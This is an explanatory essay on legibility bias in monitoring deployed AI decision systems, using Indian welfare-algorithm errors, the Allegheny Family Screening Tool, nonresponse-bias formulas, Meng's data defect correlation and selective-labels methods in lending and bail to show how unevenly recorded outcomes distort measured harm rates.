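# Legibility bias in monitoring AI decisions after deployment

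## How an AI decision becomes evidence, and who drops out on the way

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and analysing evidence about an AI system's use and effects after an organisation has released it or put it into service. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) argues that tests before release cannot supply this evidence, because the effects depend on how people and institutions use the system. Monitors may be regulators, the agency that runs the system, academics or journalists, and they rarely see what a decision does to a person. They rely on records, which someone else usually made for another purpose and which cover some people far better than others.

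Since June 2020, the Indian state of Haryana has used a database of families, the Parivar Pehchan Patra (PPP), to determine who qualifies for welfare. The PPP joins records of births, deaths, property, tax and employment. When neither electronic matching nor a field visit settles a family's income, the state derives the figure with what its documents call "logic-based artificial intelligence". Pulitzer Center's *In India, an Algorithm Declares Them Dead* (2024) reports that Dhuli Chand's old-age pension stopped in early 2022 because the PPP listed him as dead. His family went to the district offices at least ten times and filed a grievance on the chief minister's website, without result. In September 2022, aged 102, he rode through the town of Rohtak in a mock wedding procession with a placard stating that he was alive. He also met a local politician, and officials then admitted the mistake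 and released his pension.

The procession made the news, thousands of other people went to district offices, and the state opened camps to correct the data. In August 2023 the chief minister said that the state had stopped 63,353 old-age pensions based on PPP data, and that 44,050 of the recipients (70%) had turned out to be eligible. The state has kept and expanded the system. The official in charge said that it got services to the right beneficiaries and prevented leakage, and called the combined database a "single source of truth". Elsewhere, the UK's benefits department is testing an AI model that picks Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

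In the spring of 2022, a monitor reading the decision log would have seen that Chand's pension was stopped because of a death, and the entry would have looked the same if he had died. Haryana told its assembly that over three years it had stopped the pensions of 277,115 elderly people and 52,479 widows for that reason, and presumably most of them really had died. Linking the log to other government data might only have repeated the error. When another Haryana pensioner, Ram Chander, got the PPP to mark him as alive, a second database still listed him as dead. A survey drawn from the current pension roll would have missed Chand, since he was no longer on it. An audit that checked the system's decisions against the system's own data would have found nothing wrong with this one. Usage logs, which the developers of chatbots and similar products keep, would have contained nothing about him, because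 he never used the system that decided about him. His complaint was in a queue, and the press did not arrive until there was a procession.

### Legibility and legibility bias

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott used "legibility" for what states try to achieve when they arrange a population so that officials can tax it, conscript it and keep it from rebelling. In his account, officials in premodern states knew little about their subjects' wealth, their land, where they lived or even who they were. Officials gradually standardized complicated local practices, such as naming customs, so that a central office could record and compare them.

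In an essay published with Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, Scott notes that people in Durham, Connecticut, call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, while people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Both names work for residents but not for an ambulance dispatcher, so the state calls it Route 77. With such schemes, the state could most easily identify the people who already dealt with it most. To measure how far the schemes reached, Scott uses Florence's census of 1427, in which a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside.

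Rinehart's *Public Interest Comment for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration* extends the idea from states to anyone who measures anything, and notes that some groups stay illegible because they fall outside whatever process generates the data. In that wider sense, legibility is how fully a person's situation and outcomes appear in records that an institution can read and compare. Chand's neighbours knew he was alive, but they didn't have that knowledge in a form the pension office would use.

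Legibility bias is the error in a monitor's findings that arises because institutions record some affected people more fully than others. It can hide benefits as well as harms. The phrase is not an established technical term, but epidemiologists have several terms for similar problems, including two listed in *Questioning causality on sex, gender and COVID-19* (2021). Ascertainment bias arises when researchers look harder for an outcome among people exposed to some cause than among people not exposed to it. Reporting bias arises when people selectively reveal or suppress information. For example, *A Short Review of Ethical Challenges in Clinical Natural Language Processing* (2017) warns that medical notes may leave out stigmatised illnesses, and cites evidence that weight clinics do not document obesity equally well for both sexes. Legibility bias includes both problems, as well as cases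 where a person left no usable record without anyone having searched unevenly or suppressed information.

Legibility bias is also separate from bias in the AI system. Suppose a system wrongly stops 100 pensions in each of two districts of equal size. If the chance that an error is recorded (the recording probability) is 60% in the first district and 20% in the second, the monitor finds a threefold disparity that the system did not cause. Now suppose the system is unfair and wrongly stops 50 pensions in the first district and 150 in the second. With the same recording probabilities, the monitor counts 30 errors in each district and sees no disparity. Retraining the model would not correct either finding because it would not change the recording probabilities.

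### Six filters

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how harms reach public databases of AI incidents as a funnel with six filters. The first four also apply to most other sources, and the Indian welfare cases show people dropping out at each of those four.

The first filter is detection, which requires a harm that someone could notice. Between 2014 and 2019, the state of Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food-subsidy cards and rejected 142,086 new applications, all without notice, according to Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024). A family will soon notice if its rations stop, but if it never hears back about an application, it may not know that anyone has decided anything.

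Someone then has to recognise the harm as an AI failure. Telangana's matching system, Samagra Vedika, confused a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali, and his wife, Bismillah Bee, lost the family's subsidised food. She could show this only after a charity helped her trace the car's registration to its real owner. Most people have no such help, and officials tend to offer a more ordinary explanation. The Tribune's *Pension predicament* reports that when another living man was recorded as dead in Haryana, an official blamed an identity card that had not been updated in the PPP. He may well have been right. Haryana's government has never said whether its errors came from typing or from the AI, and a case that everyone treats as a clerical mistake does not reach a list of AI incidents.

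A harm is recorded only if someone makes a record of it and that record survives. One interviewee told the Pulitzer Center that when pensioners in neighbouring Rajasthan go to an office in person and try to prove their identity online, there is "no log that someone has come". The postman who used to bring the money had paper receipts.

Disclosure means the record reaches someone who reports it. Rebelo (2025), in *How to hold algorithms accountable in India*, interviewed a reporter on the Haryana story whose team had asked the state for lists of every rejected beneficiary over several years. The team received hundreds of thousands of names and addresses and could not visit them all, so they narrowed the list to names that also appeared in local media or in activists' petitions already before the courts. This was a sensible way to find solid cases, but it gave more publicity to people who already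 had some.

The last two filters, capture and scope, operate at the database. A report passes capture if the database's editors or software pick it up, and passes scope if it fits the database's definition of an incident. In September 2026 a Haryana news site described Surjan Singh, an 80-year-old who was living at home with his wife while the pension record listed him as dead since March 2025. The story, Punjab Kesari's *फरीदाबाद : 'साहब… अब तो जिंदा मान लो'* (2026), is in Hindi, and Mengesha and colleagues note that the news-based databases lean towards events reported in English. Scope can exclude a harm for being too ordinary. For example, a formula that slightly overestimates thousands of families' incomes has no natural place in a database of discrete events.

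Each filter acts only on what passed the previous one, so the pass rates multiply. The table shows how many of 1,000 harms would remain after each of the six filters, using pass rates invented for illustration.

| Filter | What has to happen | Left if 90% pass each time | Left if 70% pass each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and someone could notice it | 900 | 700 |
| Attribution | Someone recognises it as an AI failure | 810 | 490 |
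| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | 729 | 343 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches a person who reports it | 656 | 240 |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 590 | 168 |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 531 | 118 |

No single step in the right-hand column looks disastrous, but together the steps remove 88% of the harms. A gap of 20 percentage points at each filter compounds to a ratio of 4.5 to 1.

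Real losses are probably more uneven than this, because the same people tend to fail at several filters. Someone who cannot read the rejection letter is also less likely to file a complaint or know a reporter. Suppose there are 2,000 harms, half to people with a 90% chance of passing each filter and half to people with a 50% chance. About 531 harms from the first group and 16 from the second would pass every filter, so 97% of the resulting evidence would describe harms to the first group.

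Telangana shows how hard it is to interpret a count when many people have dropped out before it is made. In April 2022 the Supreme Court of India, in *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana & Ors* (2022), ordered the state to verify in the field all of the roughly 1.9 million ration cards it had cancelled under central government directives of 2016. The state received 491,899 applications, and by July 2022 it had processed 205,734 and approved 15,471, or 7.5%. These approvals suggest that at least 15,471 cards, or 0.8% of all those cancelled, were wrongly cancelled. They don't support the conclusion in the Pulitzer Center's report that at least 7.5% were wrongly rejected, because nobody applied about the other 1.4 million or so cards. Some of those cardholders must have died, moved away or known that they didn't qualify, and others may never have heard of the order, so the true error rate could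 be well below or well above 7.5%. Haryana has announced that inspectors will go door to door to re-verify about 400,000 cancelled ration cards without waiting for people to apply, according to Punjab Kesari's *हरियाणा सरकार की बड़ी राहत* (2026).

### Why some people leave few records

Missing documents are the most obvious cause. In June 2026 Haryana gave people on social security pensions 30 days to get their date of birth verified in the PPP or lose the payment (Punjab Kesari, *पेंशनधारकों के लिए बड़ी खबर*, 2026). Within two weeks, the state let elderly people who had none of the five accepted documents prove their age with the papers of a son or daughter (Punjab Kesari, *हरियाणा के लाखों बुजुर्गों के लिए राहत*, 2026). Getting one document can also require another. Daya Kor, a widow, had her pension stopped because the PPP credited her nine-year-old granddaughter with an income of 600,000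 rupees. Her son learned that he needed an income certificate to correct the PPP entry, but needed the PPP to get the certificate.

Addresses fail in a similar way. Letters, survey interviewers and field inspectors all go to the last address on file, so they miss people who move for seasonal work, stay with relatives or sleep rough. The file can also be wrong about who has moved. Rajasthan cancelled payments to about 1.3 million of its 9 million pensioners in 2023–24, citing death or migration, but some of those listed as migrants were too old and frail to have left.

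Spelling differences can harm people even when they have every document. A researcher told Rebelo that many Adivasis, India's indigenous peoples, have several names with alternate spellings, and a one-letter difference between a job card and a national ID can stop a worker from getting wages. The same mismatch can also prevent a monitor from linking the two records later.

Some people stay out of the records on purpose. Scott blames the failure of the Florentine census largely on foot-dragging by Tuscans who understood that it was about taxes and manpower. The best-known modern evidence comes from the sociologist Sarah Brayne's *Surveillance and System Avoidance* (2014), which used two long-running US surveys. One followed a national sample of 1990s school pupils into early adulthood and had about 15,000 respondents in its 2001–02 wave. The other enrolled nearly 9,000 people born between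 1980 and 1984. Respondents who had been stopped by police, arrested, convicted or imprisoned were less likely than those who had not to deal with medical providers, banks, formal employers and schools, all of which keep formal records. They were no less likely to take part in civic or religious groups, which mostly don't keep such records.

The argument depends on that contrast, because people who had simply withdrawn from society would have dropped out of church as well. But the employment result partly reflects rejection, since employers turn away applicants with criminal records, and people who have been arrested may differ from others in ways that no survey measures. The medical result is harder to explain away, because one of the surveys asked whether people had gone without care they thought they needed. This implies that monitors will find it hardest to see an AI tool's effects on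 patients or borrowers among people whom the police know well.

### Heavily recorded in one place, barely in another

Poor families can be recorded more thoroughly than richer ones. Since 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a statistical model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool on calls to its child-abuse hotline. The tool draws on the county's data warehouse, which holds records from child welfare, the jail, public mental health and addiction services, and benefit programmes. It gives the staff member who takes the call a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will later end up in foster care. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks argues in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that the tool therefore monitors families who depend on public services, and that it confuses "parenting while poor with poor parenting". Parents who pay for a private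 therapist, clinic or nanny leave no record of it there, however badly things are going at home.

The county replies that people still decide whether to open an investigation, that the score only informs that decision, and that its staff could already look up the same records by hand. An ethical review it commissioned from Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill found the tool appropriate to use, partly because it predicted risk more accurately than the alternatives. These points are a reasonable defence of the tool as an aid to staff, but they don't answer Eubanks's question about coverage. She argues about which families the data describe, though, and does not measure how many the tool misjudges.

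A monitor who evaluated the tool using data from the same warehouse would have the same uneven coverage, with a lot of detail on poor families whom the county investigated and very little on children in better-off homes whom it missed. But those poor families can be poorly recorded in other sources. A family with a thick welfare file may pay its rent in cash, borrow from relatives and put off seeing a doctor, in which case a study of an AI lending or diagnostic tool would have little data on it. "Poorly recorded people" therefore always means people who are poorly recorded in a particular source.

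## How unequal recording distorts a measured rate

Unequal recording distorts a measured harm rate when people's chance of leaving a record is related to what happened to them. If every affected person had the same chance, a monitor who saw only half the outcomes would still get the rate about right. Survey statisticians have a short formula for the size of the error from unequal recording, and it also applies to records of AI decisions.

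### Ten thousand decisions

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions, each about a different person. Of these people, 8,000 are well recorded in the monitor's source and 2,000 are poorly recorded. The system wrongly harms 5% of the first group and 15% of the second. The probability of a record, meaning that the monitor learns how the decision turned out for that person, whether well or badly, is 0.6 in the first group and 0.1 in the second. These numbers are invented, and the table shows the expected counts.

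| | Well-recorded people | Poorly recorded people | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongful harms | 400 (5%) | 300 (15%) | 700 (7%) |
| Recording probability | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 on average |
| Records | 4,800 | 200 | 5,000 |
| Recorded harms | 240 | 30 | 270 |
| Harm rate in the records | 5% | 15% | 5.4% |
| Recorded harms per 100 people | 3 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

The true harm rate is 7%, but the monitor measures 5.4%. Every record is accurate, and the recorded rate within each group is correct. The measured overall rate is too low because poorly recorded people make up 20% of those affected by the decisions but only 4% of the records.

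To get the formula, write $\pi_i$ for the recording probability of person $i$, and let $Y_i$ be 1 if the system wrongly harmed that person and 0 if it did not. The expected number of records is the sum of all the $\pi_i$, and the expected number of recorded harms is the sum of all the $\pi_i Y_i$. The recorded rate is roughly the second sum divided by the first. Dividing both sums by the number of people turns them into averages, which a bar marks:

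$$\text{recorded rate} \approx \frac{\overline{\pi Y}}{\bar{\pi}}$$

Subtracting the true rate, $\bar{Y}$, leaves the bias:

$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{\overline{\pi Y} - \bar{\pi}\,\bar{Y}}{\bar{\pi}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\pi, Y)}{\bar{\pi}}$$

The bias of a recorded average is approximately the covariance between recording probability and outcome, divided by the average recording probability. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high for the same people, negative when one tends to be high where the other is low, and zero when there is no such tendency. The result is approximate because the number of records varies by chance, but with thousands of records this hardly matters.

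In the example, the average of $\pi Y$ is 270 / 10,000, or 0.027. The product of the two averages is 0.5 × 0.07, or 0.035. The covariance is the difference, −0.008. Dividing it by 0.5 gives −0.016, so the measured rate of 5.4% is 1.6 percentage points below the true rate of 7%.

Flores Cervantes (2016), in *A More Unified Statistical Approach to Nonresponse and Weighting Adjustments*, credits the underlying model, in which each person has some probability of responding, to a 1988 paper by Jelke Bethlehem. Bethlehem (2020), in *Working with Response Probabilities*, applies the same formula to random-sample surveys that some people refuse to answer and to web polls that anyone can join. He writes the covariance equivalently as a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. The algebra does not depend on why a person is missing, so the formula applies equally to people who never complained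 and people whose files the monitor could not find.

Unequal recording can also make a system look more useful than it is. Suppose the system benefits 60% of the well-recorded people and 30% of the poorly recorded ones, for example by paying them faster. The true share who benefit is 54%. The records would include 2,880 beneficiaries from the first group and 60 from the second, a total of 2,940 out of 5,000, or 58.8%. The covariance is +0.024, and dividing it by 0.5 gives a bias of +4.8 points. Both errors make the system look better, because the people it serves worst are also the people whose outcomes are recorded least often. The true ratio is about 7.7 benefits for every harm, but the ratio in the records is 10.9.

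### Who appears to be harmed

An error of 1.6 points might not change what a regulator does, but the error about who bears the harm is much larger. Poorly recorded people suffer 300 of the 700 harms (43%) but account for only 30 of the 270 recorded harms (11%). If a monitor read the recorded cases to learn what typically goes wrong, 240 of the 270 would be about the other group.

Dividing by population makes the comparison more misleading. A monitor who divides recorded harms by the size of each group gets 3 per 100 well-recorded people and 1.5 per 100 poorly recorded people, so the group that the system harms three times as often appears to be harmed half as often. The order reverses whenever the gap in recording is wider than the gap in harm. Here, a harm is six times as likely to be recorded in the well-recorded group, which exceeds the threefold difference in harm.

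Whether a monitor makes this mistake depends on the source of its records. When records include good outcomes as well as bad ones, the monitor can divide the 30 harms by the 200 records and get the correct 15%. Complaints and news reports mostly cover people for whom something went wrong, so the monitor can only divide by the population, and it ends up charting the comparison of 3 with 1.5.

Counts can be wrong even when rates are right. Flores Cervantes points out that an unadjusted total computed from respondents alone is biased even when the average is not. If everyone in the example had a recording probability of 0.5, the monitor would find the correct rate of 7% but only 350 of the 700 harms. An agency setting aside money for compensation needs the number of people harmed as well as the rate.

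### Three kinds of missing data

Whether a monitor can correct the error depends on why the data are missing. The standard classification grew out of *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976), which introduced the term "missing at random". In *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, Mohan and Pearl (2018) explain its three categories with a school study of obesity, where school records give every pupil's age and gender but pupils report their own weight.

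Some pupils lose their questionnaires by accident. Their weights are *missing completely at random*, because the loss has nothing to do with weight, age or anything else in the study. In the AI example, this would mean that the probability of recording was the same for everyone. There would be less data, but the measured rate would not be distorted.

Now suppose the older teenagers refuse to give their weight, whatever they weigh. These weights are *missing at random*. The name is misleading, as several statisticians have complained, because the gaps are random only among pupils of the same age. Since the school knows everyone's age, the researchers can work out the obesity rate at each age from the pupils who answered, then combine those rates according to how many pupils there are of each age.

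The 10,000 decisions are in this category if the monitor knows which group every person belongs to, including the 5,000 without a record. The recorded rates are 5% for one group and 15% for the other. The simplest form of weighting combines these in the groups' true proportions, 80% and 20%, which gives 7%. The corrected rate is less precise because the 15% comes from only 200 records, and chance alone could easily move it by five points either way.

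In the last case, obese pupils are too embarrassed to report their weight. Their weights are *missing not at random*, because a pupil's weight affects whether it is recorded. For AI decisions, suppose the harmed members of the poorly recorded group have a 5% chance of leaving a record, perhaps because someone who loses a pension also loses touch with the pension office. If the group still supplies 200 records, only 15 of them show a harm. The monitor finds a group rate of 7.5%, and the correction that worked before gives 5.5% overall. If the harmed members instead have a 20% chance of leaving a record, because they complain, 60 of the 200 records show a harm and the same correction gives 10%. The true overall rate is 7% in both cases. If the monitor knows only the group and the outcome, it cannot tell from the records which situation applies.

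Evidence about AI harms probably often has this problem. Mengesha and colleagues expect acute, dramatic and obviously AI-related harms to be the most likely to reach a public incident database, and slow or diffuse harms to be among the least likely. If they are right, the chance that a harm is recorded depends on the harm itself as well as on the person.

Whether gaps in the records are missing at random also depends on what data the monitor has. Suppose the two groups differ in whether people have a fixed address, and the decision log has no field for that. The monitor can't sort people into the groups, so the gaps are missing not at random for this monitor, though they are missing at random for a colleague who has the housing file.

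Standard statistical software mostly assumes that missing data fall into one of the first two categories. Mohan and Pearl warn that if this assumption fails, the software's answer may be no less biased than one from simply dropping the incomplete cases. They are more optimistic than most earlier writers about the third category. They show that an analyst who can draw a correct diagram of what causes what, including the gaps, can sometimes recover the true value and can sometimes test the diagram against the data. But drawing the diagram requires knowing how people drop out, and the records themselves rarely contain much about that. Even the second category is ambiguous. In *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) found that leading authors had used "missing at random" for two different conditions, often without noticing.

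None of these corrections helps with people who have no chance of leaving a record. Bethlehem's model assumes that everyone has some chance of responding, but Flores Cervantes notes that real surveys always include a few people who never respond. If the second group's recording probability were zero, the monitor would find 240 harms in 4,800 records, a measured rate of 5%, and nothing in the data would indicate that a group with a 15% rate existed.

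### What 5,000 records are worth

Monitors often have a lot of data, and it is tempting to think that the amount makes up for the gaps. The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng started working on this when an agency asked him whether to trust a survey of 5% of a population or an administrative dataset covering 80% of it. His answer, in Meng (2018), *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, is an identity with three terms:

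$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma$$

Here $N$ is the number of people in the population and $n$ is the number in the data. The standard deviation $\sigma$ measures how much the outcome varies from person to person. The correlation $\rho$ is between the outcome and an indicator that equals 1 for people in the data and 0 for everyone else. Meng calls $\rho$ the data defect correlation.

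The identity is similar to the earlier covariance formula, but it is exact because it uses whether each person actually ended up in the data instead of their probability of doing so. The error is the covariance between being in the data and the outcome, divided by the share of people in the data, $f = n/N$. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations. Being in the data is a variable that is 1 for a share $f$ of people and 0 for the rest, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Dividing that by $f$ gives $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$, or $\sqrt{(N-n)/n}$.

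In the example, $\rho$ is about −0.063 and $\sigma$ is about 0.255. The middle term is 1 because half the people are in the data. Multiplying the three gives −0.016 again.

A correlation of −0.063 is one that most researchers would dismiss as negligible. To show why it isn't, Meng asks how large a simple random sample would have to be to have the same average squared error. This effective sample size is approximately

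$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{N-n} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

In the example, this comes to about 250. A monitor who picked 250 of the 10,000 people at random, and found out what happened to every one of them, would typically be off by about 1.6 points, the same as the monitor with 5,000 records. However, the monitor with the random sample would know the likely size of the error. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval, applied to the 5,000 records, gives 4.8% to 6.0%, which excludes the true rate.

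Meng's best-known application is to the 2016 US presidential election, when Donald Trump's victory surprised most people who followed the polls. Meng compared each state's result with the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey, using the 35,829 respondents whom public voter files confirmed as having voted. The correlation between responding and voting for Trump averaged about −0.005. He then considered all the polls from the last weeks of the campaign together, which he very roughly guessed might have reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. With the same correlation, those 2.3 million responses would estimate Trump's vote share about as accurately as a random sample of 400.

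In a tied race where 1% of people respond to a poll, a correlation of −0.005 between supporting Trump and responding means that about 0.95% of his supporters respond, compared with about 1.05% of everyone else. The gap is only 0.1 percentage points, but that is a tenth of the overall response rate, so the poll shows Trump losing 47.5% to 52.5%. The usual margin of error for 2.3 million responses is less than 0.1 percentage points.

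The figure of 400 is an illustration, not a measurement of the actual polls. It assumes that the correlation from one survey, before any weighting, holds for all the others, and that people answered truthfully. The correlation itself is better supported. It was negative in almost every state, and *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) found a correlation of −0.0030 in the same survey series in 2024.

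Meng's effective sample size is different from an older measure of the same name, introduced by the statistician Leslie Kish. Kish's measure accounts for the precision that a survey loses through unequal weights. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that it does not account for selection bias that remains after weighting, so a dataset can have a large effective sample size by Kish's measure and a tiny one by Meng's.

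Nobody can calculate $\rho$ from the data alone, because the variable that marks inclusion equals 1 for everyone in the data. Meng needed the election result to calculate it. There is seldom an official count of the effects of AI decisions to use in the same way. Telangana's field checks could have supplied such a count if they had covered every cancelled ration card.

### When the error disappears, and when more data help

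The covariance is zero if everyone has the same recording probability, or if the probability varies but is uncorrelated with the outcome. If the system wrongly harmed 7% of both groups, recording probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 would still produce a recorded rate of 7%. The same source can therefore be reliable for one question and misleading for another, so a monitor who has checked it for waiting times, for example, has learned little about its coverage of wrongful refusals. Two imbalances can also cancel each other out, though a monitor would have no way of knowing this.

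Collecting more data of the same kind does not reduce the bias. Suppose the system in the example makes a million decisions instead of 10,000, with the same groups and the same recording probabilities. The monitor now has 500,000 records and still estimates the rate at 5.4%. The confidence interval has narrowed to between 5.3% and 5.5%, but the estimate is still only about as accurate as one from 250 randomly sampled decisions. Meng calls this growing confidence in a wrong estimate the Big Data Paradox.

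Recording more people can make the estimate worse. In the example of 10,000 decisions, if the agency improved its online portal in a way that raised the recording probability of only the well-recorded group, from 0.6 to 0.9, the monitor would gain 2,400 records. But the recorded rate would fall from 5.4% to 5.3%, further from the truth, and the resulting 7,400 records would give an estimate only about as accurate as one from 210 randomly sampled records. If the agency instead raised the recording probability of the poorly recorded group from 0.1 to 0.6, the monitor would gain only 1,000 records, but the bias would be gone.

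The bias depends on how unequal the recording probabilities are relative to their average, so low coverage is not a problem in itself. If both recording probabilities in the example fell by half, the covariance would fall by half too, and the monitor would still find 5.4%, now in 2,500 records. Bethlehem writes that low response rates will lead to large biases. They can in the worst case, because the covariance is divided by the average recording probability.

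Very high coverage does help, because the middle term of Meng's identity shrinks to zero as the data approach the whole population. He compares an administrative dataset covering 80% of people with a 1% random survey to which 60% respond. The administrative data give the smaller error unless their data defect correlation is more than about 26 times that of the survey. At 50% coverage, the threshold is about 13 times. For a very large population, Meng would still trust the 80% dataset if its correlation were similar to those he found for the election, but he would no longer be confident about the 50% one. A log that covers every decision has no such gap, but the records of what happened to people afterwards usually have one.

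A monitor who only wants to know whether a system is getting better or worse can tolerate a bias that stays constant. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) made this argument in *Big data, big problems* to defend a COVID-19 survey they helped run through Facebook. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) had found that the survey overstated vaccination by double digits. Reinhart and Tibshirani replied that it was built to detect changes and that its figures had risen along with the official ones in each state. Their point about the survey's purpose is fair, but the comparison is not a very demanding test, because both figures could be expected to rise.

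The trend in recorded AI harms is reliable only if harm changes by the same proportion in both groups and recording stays the same. If an update doubled the harm rate among poorly recorded people from 15% to 30%, total harms would rise by 43%, from 700 to 1,000, but recorded harms would rise by only 11%, from 270 to 300. If a local help desk closed instead, and that group's recording probability fell from 0.1 to 0.05, the recorded rate would drop from 5.4% to 5.1% even though the system had not improved.

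Both formulas also assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. Meng states this as a condition for using his identity, and Reinhart and Tibshirani list this assumption among the framework's main weaknesses, because real data usually contain mistakes as well as gaps. Recording every case does not fix an error like the one in Dhuli Chand's case, which was in Haryana's decision log with the wrong reason.

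## Outcomes that the decision itself keeps out of the record

A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, and a court learns whether defendants commit new offences before trial only if a judge releases them. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, call such data selectively labelled, because earlier decisions affect which outcomes are recorded. A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict and a monitor later compares with the prediction. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that applicants' choices matter too, since a loan can default only if the lender approved it and the applicant accepted the terms.

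A lender may hold a refused applicant's income, address and full credit history, but the probability of recording whether they would repay the loan is still zero.

### A thousand loan applications

Suppose an AI system receives 1,000 loan applications and approves 600. Of those borrowers, 540 repay and 60 default, so the default rate among approved applicants is 10%. The monitor also wants to know how often the system refuses creditworthy applicants, meaning those who would repay a loan. If $x$ of the 400 refused applicants would have repaid, the system refused $x/(540+x)$ of all creditworthy applicants.

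| Refused applicants who would have repaid | All creditworthy applicants | Share of them wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 540 | 0% |
| 80 | 620 | 13% |
| 200 | 740 | 27% |
| 360 | 900 | 40% |
| 400 | 940 | 43% |

The lender's files would be identical in all five cases. In the 40% row, refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved ones. That is unlikely if the model predicts repayment well, but the monitor is still trying to find out whether it does.

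The range is wider for groups that the system refuses more often. Suppose it approves only 300 of 1,000 applicants from another group, and 270 of them repay. The default rate is again 10%, so a report on defaults would show no difference between the groups. But the share of creditworthy applicants wrongly refused could be as high as 72% (700 of 970).

One way to estimate how often refused applicants would have repaid is to assume that they would repay as often as similar approved applicants. This assumption can fail when people make the decisions, because they may act on information that nobody recorded. For example, a judge might release a defendant partly because his family came to court. Released defendants could then be safer than detained ones with identical files.

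A fully automated system avoids most of that problem because it uses only recorded data, but if it refuses everyone who scores below 600, it leaves no approved applicants with a score of 550 for comparison. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets a single estimate instead of a range by making two assumptions. It assumes that outcomes are missing at random, which may be false if people decide for unrecorded reasons. It also assumes that everyone had some chance of having a recorded outcome, which is false under a fixed cut-off.

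Retraining adds a further difficulty, which *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) examines. In its setting, people respond to the published model, so each model affects the population that the next one learns from. The decision-maker still sees outcomes only for the people it accepts. If creditworthy people stop applying because they expect a refusal, for example, they won't appear even in the list of refused applicants.

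### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Lakkaraju and colleagues found a way to test an AI model by using the fact that some decision-makers approve more people than others. Suppose two loan officers each receive 1,000 applicants at random. The strict officer approves 600, of whom 60 default. The lenient officer approves 800, of whom 112 default. The monitor takes the lenient officer's 800 borrowers, whose outcomes are all known, and removes the 200 that the model rates riskiest. That leaves 600, the same number that the strict officer approved. If only 45 of them defaulted, the model has done better than the strict officer at the same approval rate.

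Lakkaraju and colleagues call this method contraction and designed it to work even when officers act on unrecorded information. It doesn't require guessing what refused applicants would have done. But it assumes the model would also refuse everyone the lenient officer refused, so it is less reliable if the two often disagree.

The same comparison can narrow the range of possible wrongful refusals. Because assignment was random, both officers should have received about the same number of creditworthy applicants. The lenient officer had 688 borrowers who repaid, and the strict officer had only 540. The strict officer therefore refused at least about 148 creditworthy people. The number could be as high as 348 if everyone the lenient officer refused would also have repaid. This means the strict officer refused between 22% and 39% of creditworthy applicants. Without the comparison, the range would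 be 0% to 43%.

The upper limit has hardly moved, because nobody knows what would have happened to the 200 people whom even the lenient officer refused. If every officer refuses people without a fixed address, comparing officers cannot show whether such people would repay. In *A Causal Approach for Selective Labels*, Mathioudakis identifies a related drawback of contraction, which is that it can compare a model with human decision-makers only at approval rates that some of them used.

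Random assignment is essential. If a bank sends its difficult applications to senior staff, a senior officer's low approval rate may reflect the applicants more than the officer. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls earlier uses of differences in approval rates between officers largely heuristic. It treats the assignment as an instrumental variable, which is something that affects the decision but is unrelated to the applicant's unrecorded traits.

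Assignment must also affect the outcome only through the decision, according to *Leniency Designs* (2025), a practical guide to these methods. This condition would fail if a lenient officer also offered longer repayment terms. Bail has a similar complication that the standard example leaves out. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, a judge may set an amount that the defendant has to pay, and the money at stake gives a released defendant a reason to return to court.

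Leniency can be hard to measure, too. If an officer has handled only 20 applications, their approval rate is mostly luck, and with many such officers the errors can bias the result. *Leniency Designs* recommends an estimator called UJIVE, which leaves out each person's own case when calculating their leniency measure. This deals with the noise but does not correct for non-random assignment.

Another common assumption is that decision-makers differ in strictness but would rank people in much the same way. In the example, the lenient officer approved 200 more people and had 52 more defaults, which suggests a 26% default rate among the extra borrowers. That is correct if the lenient officer would have approved everyone the strict officer approved. If the two officers favoured different people, the 26% does not describe any identifiable group.

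*Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example with three judges who each decide whether 600 negligent and 400 diligent people are liable for an accident. The judge with the highest share of liability findings, 59%, wrongly finds only 20 diligent people liable. The judge with the lowest share, 51%, wrongly finds 180 liable. Suppose a wrongful finding raises a diligent person's chance of later negligence from 10% to 20%, and findings have no effect on negligent people. The apparently harshest judge would then have 16 fewer cases of later negligence than the apparently mildest one. Being found liable only makes some people less careful in this example, but a researcher who looked only at each judge's overall rates would conclude that it makes people more careful.

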